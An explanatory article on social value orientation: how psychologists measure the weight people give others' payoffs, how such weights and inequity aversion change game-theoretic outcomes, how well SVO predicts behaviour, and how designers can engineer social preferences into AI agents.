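# Social value orientation and engineered social preferences in AI agents

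## What is social value orientation, and how is it measured?

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own. Psychologists infer it from choices about dividing money or points with a stranger. Suppose someone can take one of three splits: $480 for themselves and $480 for the stranger, $540 and $280, or $480 and $80. The first has the largest total and divides it equally. The second pays the chooser most. The third puts the chooser furthest ahead of the stranger, by $400, which some people want even though it pays them no more than the first split and $60 less than the second.

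Van Lange, Otten and colleagues (1997), in *Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations*, gave 573 people on a university campus in Amsterdam this choice and eight similar ones, using points instead of dollars. In at least six of the nine choices, 248 people took the equal split, 164 took the most for themselves and 46 took the biggest lead over the other person. The other 115 answered too inconsistently to fit any group. Fewer than a third of the people came close to taking the 540 points every time, which is what everyone would do if people cared only about their own gain, as many economic models assume.

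Economists say a person has a social preference when their ranking of outcomes depends on what others receive. Social value orientation (SVO) is a narrower idea because it reduces that dependence to one number.

### Social dilemmas and decomposed games

The concept grew out of research on social dilemmas, situations in which each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if everyone does so. For example, suppose two strangers have $10 each. Each can keep the money or give it to the other, and an experimenter doubles any money given. If both give, each ends up with $20, and if both keep, each ends up with $10. If only one gives, the keeper ends up with $30 and the giver with nothing. Keeping pays $10 more than giving whatever the other person does, so two people who consider only their own payoff end up with $10 each instead of $20.

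Some people give in games like this, but it is hard to tell why from a single move. A person who keeps the $10 may care nothing for the stranger, or may care a fair amount and expect the stranger to keep theirs. David Messick and Charles McClintock avoided this problem in *Motivational Bases of Choice in Experimental Games* (1968) with what psychologists now call a decomposed game. One person picks from a menu of splits, and the other person cannot affect the result. The chooser doesn't have to predict what the other person will do, so the choice should depend only on how the chooser ranks the outcomes. The dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with another who has no say, is the version most familiar to economists.

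### The plane and the angle

Griesinger and Livingston (1973) represented social value orientation (SVO) geometrically. Each split is a point on a plane, with the chooser's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. A person's orientation is the direction on that plane in which they would most like the outcome to move, and the SVO angle is the angle between that direction and the horizontal axis.

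At 0°, the chooser cares only about their own payoff. At 45°, they value a dollar for the other person as much as a dollar for themselves, and at 90° they care only about the other person's payoff. Angles in between express partial concern. At 20°, for example, a dollar for the other person is worth about 36 cents of the chooser's own, because the tangent of 20° is about 0.36. Below 0°, the chooser counts the other person's gain as a loss. At −45°, a dollar for the other person is as bad as losing a dollar themselves, so the chooser cares only about the size of their lead.

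Four of these directions have names: altruistic (90°), prosocial (45°), individualistic (0°) and competitive (−45°). Psychologists often group individualists and competitors together as proselfs. Pure altruists rarely appear in experiments, perhaps because the other person is nearly always an anonymous stranger with no special need. The scale is continuous, and many people fall between these types.

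A single angle cannot express everything people mean by fairness. Splits of 75 and 75 and of 50 and 100 have the same total, so someone at exactly 45° should be indifferent between them. But Van Lange and colleagues define prosocials as people who want both a high joint outcome and an equal one, and most instruments cannot distinguish these two preferences.

### Three instruments

The nine choices from Amsterdam make up the triple dominance measure. In each choice, one option is best for joint gain and equality, one for own gain and one for relative gain. A respondent is assigned to a type if at least six answers match it. On the printed form, *Triple Dominance Measure of Social Value Orientation*, respondents read that the other person is a stranger they will not knowingly meet, and that this stranger is making choices too. Van Lange and colleagues added the second detail to make the task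 feel somewhat interdependent. It may also reintroduce some of what the decomposed game was meant to exclude, because respondents can now wonder how generous the stranger is being. The larger drawback is the coarse output. The scoring rule discards the answers of someone who picks five equal splits and four selfish options, even though that is a sensible set of choices.

The ring measure comes from Liebrand's *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour* (1984). It consists of 24 choices, each between two neighbouring points on a circle centred on zero, so some payoffs are losses. One pair, reproduced in UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, offers either $14.50 for the chooser and a loss of $3.90 for the other person, or $13.00 and a loss of $7.00. The second option is worse for both people, and its only advantage is a wider gap between them ($20.00 instead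 of $18.40), so a person who picks it is probably competing. Adding the 24 chosen points as vectors gives a single vector whose direction is the SVO angle and whose length shows how consistently the person chose.

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider measure, which is now a common choice. The measure places the four ideal types on a circle centred at 50 points for each person. With the respondent's own payoff listed first, the altruist is at (50, 100), the prosocial at (85, 85), the individualist at (100, 50) and the competitor at (85, 15). Six straight lines join these points, one for each pair. Each line is one item, on which the respondent marks the split they like best. In the paper version, each line has nine marked positions.

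### Scoring one person

To score the slider, take the average the respondent gave themselves and the average they gave the other across the six items, subtract 50 from each, and convert the ratio into an angle:

SVO angle = arctan((mean other − 50) / (mean self − 50))

The table follows a person who always chooses the most equal split on offer, and next to them an individualist.

| Item | Range (self, other) | Equality seeker | Individualist |
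|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (85, 85) to (85, 15) | (85, 85) | (85, 50) |
| 2 | (85, 15) to (100, 50) | (100, 50) | (100, 50) |
| 3 | (50, 100) to (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
| 4 | (50, 100) to (85, 15) | (63, 68) | (85, 15) |
| 5 | (100, 50) to (50, 100) | (75, 75) | (100, 50) |
| 6 | (100, 50) to (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (100, 50) |
| Mean | | (82.17, 74.67) | (92.5, 50) |
| Angle | | 37.5° | 0° |

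For the equality seeker, subtracting 50 leaves 32.17 and 24.67. Their ratio is 0.767, and the angle with that tangent is 37.5°. Without the subtraction, the individualist would score 28° because every payoff in the measure is positive.

Item 1 doesn't determine what an individualist will choose, because their own payoff is 85 wherever they stop. The table puts them in the middle, but a pure individualist could choose any point on that line and so score anywhere from −7.82° to 7.82°. The most common score that Murphy and colleagues recorded was 7.82°. Someone gets this score by taking the most for themselves in every other item and giving the stranger the full 85 in Item 1, where doing so doesn't reduce their own payoff.

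The ideal types do not score 90°, 45°, 0° and −45° because the items in the table limit the payoffs they can choose. A perfect altruist can choose (50, 100) in only three of the items. In the other three, the most generous choice still gives them 85 or 100, which raises their own average payoff and lowers their score to 61.39°. A perfect competitor scores −16.26° for a similar reason. Someone who maximises the joint total can score anywhere between 37.09° and 52.91°, because every option in item 5 has a total of 150.

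Murphy and colleagues then drew each boundary halfway between the nearest scores of neighbouring types:

- Altruists score above 57.15°.
- Prosocials score between 22.45° and 57.15°.
- Individualists score between −12.04° and 22.45°.
- Competitors score below −12.04°.

A slider score therefore cannot be read directly as an angle on the plane. Someone who cares only about the other person is at 90° on the plane but scores about 61° on the slider.

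### How well the instruments hold up

For the first test of the slider, Murphy and colleagues recruited 56 people at a European university for three sessions, each a week apart. Each session combined two of the three instruments. After each session, a lottery picked four people, and the experimenters carried out one of each winner's decisions, with each point worth half a Swiss franc. Averaged over all instruments and sessions, about 59% of people came out as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and 3% as competitive.

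Slider angles from sessions one week apart correlated at .915. Ring angles correlated at .60, but those sessions were two weeks apart, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Ring angles from the first session correlated at .68 with slider angles from the third, over the same two weeks. The ring therefore predicted later slider angles slightly better than later ring angles, which suggests that noise in the ring accounts for much of the difference. The slider's six items also compare every pair of ideal types, so a researcher can check within a session whether a person who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C. On the slider, 98% of people passed this check, while only 55% of the same people gave coherent answers on the ring.

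All of this evidence comes from a few dozen people, and only 46 completed both slider sessions. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) compared the slider with the triple dominance measure in a far larger sample of 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions, who had answered both. About 10% failed the slider's consistency check, compared with 2% in the original study. The two measures assigned the same type to 69.6% of the people whom the triple dominance rule could classify.

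Competitors account for over a third of the mismatches. They made up 13.7% of the people classified by triple dominance and 2.7% of the people who took the slider. Of the 913 people classified as competitors by triple dominance, the slider classified 532 as individualists. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the slider's items. Competitors and individualists prefer the same split in items 3 to 6, so only the first two items can distinguish them.

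That cannot be the full explanation, because another 215 of the 913 came out as prosocial. Liu and colleagues suggest that the format matters too. People who would never drag a slider all the way to a competitive option may still choose it when it is one of three separate options, in which case triple dominance counts too many competitors. The slider's continuous score predicted people's trust in others and their small courtesies to strangers better than either set of categories did. For a study of rivalry, however, a low slider score is weak evidence that competitors are absent, especially in countries where they seem to be common. Triple dominance classified 3.3% of the Swedish sample and 31.0% of the South African sample as competitors.

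### Equality or joint gain

The equality seeker in the table scored 37.5°, and a person who cared only about the joint total could score the same. Murphy and colleagues wrote nine secondary items to tell the two apart. Each item is again a line of possible splits, including one that gives both people the same amount. On the line from (100, 50) to (70, 100), someone who wants equality chooses (81, 81), for a total of 162. Someone who wants the largest total chooses (70, 100), which raises it to 170 but leaves the chooser with 30 points less than the stranger.

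Scoring uses the average distance of the person's choices from the most equal splits and their average distance from the splits with the highest total. Dividing the first average by the sum of both gives an index from 0, for pure inequality aversion (a dislike of unequal outcomes), to 1, for pure pursuit of joint gain.

Among 79 consistently prosocial people from this study and a second one, the most common result was pure joint gain, at 29%. The rest were spread widely over the scale, and the group's median was 0.571. Murphy and colleagues also report that 54% of the group leaned towards equality and 45% towards joint gain. This conflicts with the median, since a median above 0.5 puts at least half the group on the joint-gain side. The two percentages may have been swapped. Either way, people classed as prosocial would disagree about what to choose when the larger total comes with the less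 equal split.

### From measuring a weight to setting one

The designer of an AI agent has to supply the weight on others' outcomes that psychologists estimate in people, and can do so in several ways. If the agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, the designer can make that reward depend partly on what other agents receive. With a language model, the designer can describe a concern for others in the prompt, which is the text given to the model before it answers, or train the model further on examples or rewards that favour such a concern. The designer can also leave the prompt and training unchanged and add a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's internal computations while it runs.

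## How does caring about another's payoff change a game?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. Defecting earns a player 2 more points than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. Two players who want only points for themselves will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although both would have gotten 3 by cooperating.

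This argument assumes that players value only the payoffs the rules assign them. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut dropped that assumption in *Interpersonal Relations* (1978), a founding text of interdependence theory in psychology. They distinguished given payoffs, which the rules assign, from effective payoffs, which are the same outcomes as the player values them. People act on the effective payoffs, so two people under the same rules can in effect be playing different games.

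### From given to effective payoffs

Kelley and Thibaut called the step from given to effective payoffs a transformation. The simplest kind changes the value of each outcome. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, lists four versions from their book: a player may want to maximise the other person's outcome, maximise the joint outcome, reduce the difference between the two outcomes, or increase it.

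In the prisoner's dilemma above, a pure altruist's effective payoff is the other player's points. Cooperating is worth 3 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting is worth 0 and 1, so the altruist always cooperates. A competitor gets a lead of 5 or a tie by defecting, and a tie or a deficit of 5 by cooperating, so it always defects. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) used the same two types to explain the theory to designers of learning agents.

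Kelley and Thibaut also described transformations that involve more than revaluing single outcomes. One person may commit to a move early, which changes the choice the other faces, or the pair may take turns. Taking turns at defecting would give each player an average of 2.5 points in this game, which is better than the 1 point from mutual defection but worse than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

It is hard to establish whether people start from a selfish valuation and then revise it. *Commitment, Pro-Relationship Behavior, and Trust in Close Relationships* (Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues, 1999) describes the given preference as a gut reaction. If Mary is rude to John, his impulse is to be rude back, and he has to overcome it to act for the good of the relationship. The paper cites research in which people with plenty of time to react to such a provocation responded more constructively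 than people who had to react quickly. The difference did not appear when people had no selfish impulse to overcome. These results fit a two-step process, although some people may have used the extra time to work out that retaliating would hurt them later.

Kelley tried to measure the two steps separately. He asked 96 students how satisfied they would be with various events in a relationship, both when their partner had no preference and when their partner had a clear one. Borden objects that these are two different situations rather than one situation before and after a transformation. Borden also argues that partners in a long relationship have already absorbed some of each other's wishes, so there may be no purely selfish valuation left to measure.

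The problem is smaller in a laboratory game, where the experimenter sets the given payoffs. It is smaller still for a learning agent, because the designer specifies both the environment's reward and anything added to it.

### A fixed weight on the other player's points

Suppose a player values each outcome like this:

effective payoff = own points + w × other's points

The weight w is the tangent of the SVO angle. The last column of the table uses w = 1/2, an angle of about 26.6°.

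| Player's move | Other's move | Given payoffs (player, other) | Effective payoff | With w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | (3, 3) | 3 + 3w | 4.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | (0, 5) | 5w | 2.5 |
| Defect | Defect | (1, 1) | 1 + w | 1.5 |

If w is the weight a player puts on the other player's payoff, cooperating with a defector is better when 5w > 1 + w, so w must exceed 1/4 (14.0°). Cooperating with a cooperator is better when 3 + 3w > 5, so w must exceed 2/3 (33.7°). Each threshold is the number of points the player gives up by cooperating divided by the number the other player gains. The player gives up 1 point to raise a defector's payoff by 4, but 2 points to raise a cooperator's by 3.

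In this game, a player needs less concern for the other's payoff to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because cooperating with a defector raises the other's payoff more and lowers the player's own payoff less. The weight on the other's payoff is fixed, so it doesn't depend on what the other player deserves.

If both players put the same weight on each other's payoff, they both defect when that weight is below 1/4 and both cooperate when it is above 2/3. Between these thresholds, where someone at 20° falls, each wants to do the opposite of the other. This situation is called Chicken. It has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises, which are outcomes where neither player could do better by changing only their own move. In both, the player who defects gets 5 points and the player who cooperates gets nothing. The total is 5, compared with 2 for selfish players.

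The rules don't determine which player gets the 5 points. There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. If each puts a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff, each cooperates with probability 2/3, so both defect one time in nine. The probability that each cooperates rises from 0 to 1 as the weight goes from 1/4 to 2/3.

Not every social dilemma has this middle range. In the earlier example of doubled gifts between strangers, giving always costs $10 and is always worth $20 to the other person, so both thresholds are 1/2.

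Kelley and Thibaut measured how far two people's interests agree with an index of correspondence, which runs from −1 to 1. Borden likens it to a correlation between the two people's outcomes. For the given payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the index is about −0.69. If each player gives the other's payoff a weight of 2/3, it rises to 0.64. It reaches 1 when both weights are 1, because each player then values every outcome at the sum of the two payoffs. Players can therefore care enough about each other to cooperate while their interests still differ.

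The result also depends on both players' orientations. When a prosocial player at 45° meets an individualist, the individualist defects and the prosocial player still cooperates. The prosocial player gets 0 points but prefers this outcome to mutual defection, because they value (0, 5) at 5 and mutual defection at only 2.

### Disliking inequality

Many people would refuse to give up a point so that someone exploiting them could have four more. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, model such people as inequity averse, meaning that they dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, the utility of player i, who receives x_i while player j receives x_j, is:

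U_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The weight α applies when the player has less than the other player (disadvantageous inequity), and β applies when the player has more (advantageous inequity). Fehr and Schmidt assume β is no larger than α, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead.

Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1. With β at 1/2, a player who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player, because giving it away costs them a dollar but narrows the gap by two. With β at 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. α has no upper limit. A player who is behind, with α at 4, would pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

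Requiring β to be at least 0 rules out people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out because they would have almost no effect on the equilibria of the experiments in question.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is still worth 3 to an inequity-averse player because the payoffs are equal. Defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, which falls to 3 when β reaches 0.4, so mutual cooperation is stable at or above that value. Defecting against a defector is worth 1, while cooperating with one is worth −5α, which is never above zero. An inequity-averse player therefore always does better by defecting against a defector, and a larger α widens the difference.

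The threshold of 0.4 is the earlier threshold of 2/3 in another form. When the player is ahead, the utility function simplifies to (1 − β) × own + β × other. At β = 0.4, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so a point for the other player is worth two-thirds of a point for oneself. When the player is behind, the function becomes (1 + α) × own − α × other, so the other player's points lower utility. The player is therefore prosocial when ahead and competitive when behind, a combination that no single SVO angle can express.

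Once β is above 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If α and β are both 1/2, cooperating is worthwhile only if a player thinks the other is at least 7/8 likely to cooperate. If α is 2 instead, that threshold rises to about 96%, because being exploited is worse for the player. A player who puts a fixed weight above 2/3 on the other's payoff would cooperate whatever they expect the other to do.

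Fehr and Schmidt show that, under certain conditions, one selfish player can cause everyone else in a group to contribute nothing to a public good, even if the others care a great deal about equity. Under other conditions, a few inequity-averse players can give a selfish majority a reason to contribute. The chance to punish free riders can help, because a player with a high α may be willing to pay to reduce a free rider's lead. Designers have since used inequity aversion as a training reward for learning agents.

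*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) covers both fixed weights and inequity aversion. Its formula gives the other's payoff one weight when the player is ahead and another when the player is behind, and puts the remaining weight on the player's own payoff. If the weight when behind is above 0.2, the player prefers to cooperate with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma. This matches the earlier threshold of 1/4, because a weight of 0.2 leaves 0.8 for the player's own payoff, and 0.2 divided by 0.8 is 1/4.

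In their experiments, people cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences between payoffs. The formula also lowers the weight on a player's payoff if that player has misbehaved, so someone can be generous to strangers and still refuse to help a known defector.

In the prisoner's dilemma, people who score as prosocial on the slider would cooperate with a cooperator, whether they seek equality or the largest total payoff. Against a defector, those who seek the largest total would still cooperate, because doing so raises the total from 2 to 5, while those who seek equality would defect.

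### How much concern is enough?

Game theorists have used thresholds like these to measure how hard cooperation is to achieve in a game. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest multiple at which an outcome with the highest possible total payoff is a Nash equilibrium.

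In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and reduces the total by 1, from 6 to 5. Apt and Schäfer call the ratio of the gain to the loss the appeal factor of the move. Here, both the appeal factor and the game's selfishness level are 2. This level is equivalent to a weight of 2/3 on the other player's points, because the total includes the player's own points. Adding twice the total to the player's own points puts a weight of 3 on those points and 2 on the other's.

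A larger group can require more or less concern for others, depending on the game. In one of Apt and Schäfer's public goods games, an authority multiplies all contributions and divides the result equally among the players. If the authority doubles the contributions, the selfishness level is 0.5 for four players and 0.8 for ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of their own contribution in a larger group. These levels correspond to weights of 1/3 and 4/9 on the others' payoffs. In Apt and Schäfer's prisoner's dilemma for many players, each act of cooperation helps everyone else, so cooperation requires less concern in a larger group.

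Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including Apt and Schäfer's versions of the tragedy of the commons and of price competition between firms. In these games, no weight below 1 is enough.

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider agents who agree in advance to share part of their rewards with each other. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation is still the best choice. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma keep a share s and give the rest to each other. Mutual cooperation still gives each of them 3 points, but defecting on a cooperator now gives 5s, which is no better than 3 once s is 0.6 or lower. The self-interest level is therefore 0.6. At that level, the ratio of the reward given away to the reward kept is 40/60, which is again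 2/3.

The two measures agree in the prisoner's dilemma, although their standards differ. Apt and Schäfer require only that the best outcome be an equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues require that cooperation be each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In this game, an agent needs more concern for the other's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector, so a pair that meets the first standard also meets the second.

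The standards give different results in the stag hunt, where hunting the stag together is best for both players but neither wants to hunt it alone. Selfish players can already sustain the joint hunt, so the selfishness level is 0. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be worthwhile even when the other player doesn't cooperate, so in their version of the game each player can keep at most two-thirds of their reward.

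Sharing rewards can create the same incentives as caring about another player, but it also changes how many points each player receives. At the 60% threshold in the prisoner's dilemma, an exploited cooperator receives 2 of the defector's 5 points if rewards are shared, but nothing if the cooperator only cares about the defector. Selfish players also have a reason to agree to share, as long as each keeps slightly less than 60% of their own reward, because they can then expect 3 points each instead of 1.

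With more than two agents, it matters who receives the shared reward. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a circle, each of whom either defects and gains 1 point or cooperates and gives the next player 3 points. If each player divides the shared part of their reward equally between the other two, they can keep up to 60% of their rewards and still do at least as well by cooperating as by defecting. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits them, they can keep up to 75%.

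*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to Markov games, in which agents make a series of moves and each move can change the situation they face next. It includes a contribution game in which self-interested agents give nothing. Agents contribute partially if they keep a smaller share of their rewards, and fully only if they keep even less. Partial concern for others therefore leads everyone to cooperate partially in that game, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it can leave one player with everything.

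### When both players are altruists

McKee and colleagues trained whole populations of learning agents to be pure altruists, with a target angle of 90°. Two pure altruists do well in the prisoner's dilemma, earning 3 points each, but in other games they can do worse than two selfish players.

Suppose two housemates have four portions of food, and each can take food or leave it for the other. If both take food, they get two portions each. If only one takes food, that person gets all four portions. If both leave it, half of it spoils and they get one portion each.

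| | Other takes | Other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes** | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| **Player leaves** | (0, 4) | (1, 1) |

A selfish player takes the food no matter what the other does, since two portions are better than none and four are better than one. Two selfish housemates therefore get two portions each. A pure altruist cares only about what the other person gets. If the other takes the food, leaving it gives the other four portions instead of two. If the other leaves it, leaving it too gives the other one portion instead of none. Two altruists therefore both leave the food and get one portion each. This is worse even by their own standard, because each wanted the other to have more. Their effective payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which leaving the food counts as defecting.

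Both housemates are certain to leave the food only when w is above 3 (71.6°), an extreme weight at which each values the other's portion more than three times as much as their own. When w is below 1 (45°), both take, because taking is better whatever the other does. Between 45° and 71.6°, leaving is better if the other takes, and taking is better if the other leaves, so one may eat everything while the other goes hungry.

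Strong inequity aversion can lead to the same waste. If β is above 0.75, a player's best reply to a housemate who leaves the food is to leave it too, because taking it would put the player four portions ahead. It is still stable for both to take the food, so these housemates get one portion each only if each expects the other to leave it.

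## How well does the measure predict what people do?

Prosocials cooperate more than proselfs in social dilemmas, but a person's orientation only weakly predicts their next move. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of .30 between people's SVO and their cooperation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

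Suppose half of a group are prosocials, half are proselfs, and half of the group cooperates. If the correlation between orientation and cooperation is .30, 65% of the prosocials cooperate and 35% of the proselfs do. Someone who predicts each person's move from their orientation will be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Orientation accounts for 9% of the variation in cooperation (.30 squared).

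Correlations of this size are normal for personality measures. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 770 studies of 51 traits and found that average correlations with behaviour in six economic games ranged from −.18 to .26. Prediction is difficult partly because people are not very consistent from game to game. Thielmann and colleagues put the correlation between the same person's choices in two different games at about .40.

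Balliet and colleagues found a higher correlation in studies that didn't pay participants (.39) than in studies that did (.23). In the example above, those correlations correspond to being right about 70% and about 62% of the time. In unpaid studies, people who like to appear generous can do so in both the questionnaire and the game without giving up any money, which may inflate the correlation. The correlation was also higher in games where players give to others or to a common fund (.29) than in games where they take from a common fund (.22).

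### What people expect of others

A person who wants everyone to cooperate may still defect if they expect others to defect. In 1977, the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel proposed that people cooperate only when cooperation is their goal and they expect the other person to cooperate. Under this goal-expectation hypothesis, prosocials cooperate when they expect cooperation, while proselfs defect regardless of what they expect.

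Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues tested this prediction in a meta-analysis, *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2018). They also tested whether prosocials cooperate more partly because they expect more cooperation from others.

In 33 studies with 4,793 people, prosocials expected more cooperation from others than proselfs did, by 0.405 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen prosocial expects more cooperation than a randomly chosen proself about 61% of the time. This may be because people assume that others are like them. Proselfs may also have learned to expect selfishness because their own behaviour provokes it.

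Cooperation correlated much more strongly with expectations of others' cooperation (.626) than with orientation (.317). Pletzer and colleagues used these figures to estimate how much of orientation's effect on cooperation operates through expectations. Orientation correlated with expectations at .207. Among people with the same orientation, cooperation rose by about .585 standard deviations for each standard deviation of expected cooperation. Multiplying the two gives .121, or about 38% of the .317 correlation. Expectations do not explain the remaining .196.

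The data did not support the prediction about proselfs. Expected and actual cooperation correlated at .684 among prosocials and .581 among proselfs, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only ten studies reported separate figures for the two groups, so the analysis could have missed a real difference. The correlation was weaker in repeated games (.439) than in single-round games (.650), though it should be stronger if proselfs cooperate with a cooperative partner to keep a profitable relationship going.

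These correlations don't show what causes what. Someone who has decided to keep their money may justify it by assuming that the other person will do the same. Pletzer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies, which found the same correlation whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. That is only weak evidence against self-justification, because people may make up their minds before anyone asks them anything. Experiments that change people's expectations are more convincing, and several have raised cooperation this way. However, Pletzer and colleagues also cite a 2010 study in which expectations affected prosocials but not proselfs, as Pruitt and Kimmel would have predicted.

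Inequity aversion fits these results better than a fixed weight on the other person's payoff, because it can lead people to cooperate only when they expect the other person to.

If cooperation depends on both a value and a belief, a change in cooperation does not show which of them changed. The inequity-averse player from earlier, with α and β both at 1/2, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only when at least 87.5% sure that the other player will. At 80%, this player defects. They will start to cooperate if their confidence rises to 90% while their values stay the same, or if β rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while their confidence stays at 80%. An observer who sees only the moves cannot distinguish the two cases.

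People with different values can also behave alike. In a 1975 experiment by Michael Kuhlman and Alfred Marshello, individualists cooperated with a partner who played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move. Prosocials cooperated with nearly any partner who didn't constantly defect, and competitors defected against everyone. If every partner had played tit-for-tat, prosocials and individualists would have been hard to tell apart. According to the 2025 review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, proselfs also cooperate about as much as prosocials when they have an economic incentive to do so.

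### Trait or state?

Psychologists disagree about how much SVO is a lasting personality trait and how much it is a state, meaning a motive that situations can activate. On the state view, the same person may be prosocial in one setting and individualistic in another.

The main evidence for the trait view is that scores change little over time. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, gave the slider to 495 members of a representative Dutch panel monthly for six months. Correlations between scores from any two months ranged from .66 to .84 and were lowest between the first and last months. Among the 230 people who answered every time, about 78% of the variation in scores came from differences between people, and the rest from changes within the same person.

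These choices were hypothetical, but a large study suggests that paying people does not make their scores less stable. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, followed American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk and paid them for one of their slider choices each time. Scores one week apart correlated at .79. The correlation was .64 after two years and .58 after four, when about 400 of the original 1,009 people remained. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues mention a smaller study in which the correlation over one week was .75 for students who made unpaid choices, but .35 for 62 students who made paid ones.

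Over two years, people's choices correlated at only .45 in the dictator game and .33 in the prisoner's dilemma. Broader personality traits tend to be steadier than slider scores. Frei and colleagues cite a four-year correlation of .68 for agreeableness, and conclude that the slider falls between a personality trait and a single behaviour. The slider is probably steadier than the games partly because it averages six choices, which reduces noise. Choices in the prisoner's dilemma can also change when people's expectations about the other player change.

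Frei and colleagues suggest that people are consistent about whether to consider others at all, while the situation affects how much they do so. Their evidence is the four-year correlations for individual slider items, which were .55 for the item running from altruism to competition, .24 for altruism to prosociality, and .31 for individualism to competition. But nearly everyone answers the last two items the same way. On the item between individualism and competition, members of the Dutch panel gave themselves an average of about 99.5 out of a possible 100 points. When answers differ so little, small slips can change how people rank, and the correlation will be low even if their preferences are stable.

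Repeated play provides better evidence that situations influence behavior. Bouman and Dijkstra (2025), in *Social value orientation and learning in repeated step-level public goods games*, put 120 people into groups of five for six rounds of a game in which a group earned a shared benefit only if its contributions reached a threshold. SVO predicted what people did at the start, but the relationship almost disappeared after the first interaction. The players' values may have stayed the same, since they no longer had to guess how the others would behave. The result may be specific to this kind of game. Balliet and colleagues had expected SVO to matter more in single-round games than in repeated ones, and found that it did not.

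The disagreement between the slider and triple dominance also seems to support the state view. Liu and colleagues attribute the slider's low count of competitors to its items, but they also suggest that the available options can change how people choose. Prosocials made more prosocial choices in slider items that included a competitive option than in similar items without one.

That comparison is flawed because the items differ in other ways. The chooser can give the other person more without losing any points in item 1, which has a competitive option, but loses up to 15 points by doing so in item 6, which has none. Liu and colleagues also compare items 4 and 5, but the most equal split in item 4 is (63, 68), which counts as 54°, while the equal split in item 5 counts as 45°. Prosocials could therefore score higher on items 1 and 4 even if they ignored the competitive options. The disagreement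 between the instruments is good evidence that a menu limits what people can reveal about their preferences, but not that it changes those preferences.

### Outside the laboratory

Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocials gave more to charity, volunteered more and did more for the environment than proselfs. Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet (2010) found that prosocials were also more likely to volunteer for psychology experiments, so research on volunteers may overstate how common prosocials are. However, Frei and colleagues note that slider scores from the first two waves of their panel correlated only weakly with people's own reports of helping others.

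Economic games have a similar problem. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which behaviour in social preference games had an average correlation of .14 with behaviour in the field. Only 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant. With a correlation of .14, predictions in the earlier example would be right 57% of the time.

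Wang and Navarro-Martinez suspected that the games were too abstract. They had students play versions of the dictator game and, on a later day, paid them €15 in cash just before they walked past a charity collector on campus. Choices in the standard game did little to predict who would donate. Predictions became much better as the researchers made the game more like the encounter, with a recipient in real need, money that the player had earned, and a face-to-face request. These changes did not help predict which students would later open a link about volunteering, so a game that predicts one kind of generosity fairly well may predict another poorly.

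Researchers also lack an agreed list of what the games should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, examined 52 papers from leading economics journals and found references to 46 field settings, from tipping to military action. Without an agreed list, researchers can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant or justify a successful one afterwards.

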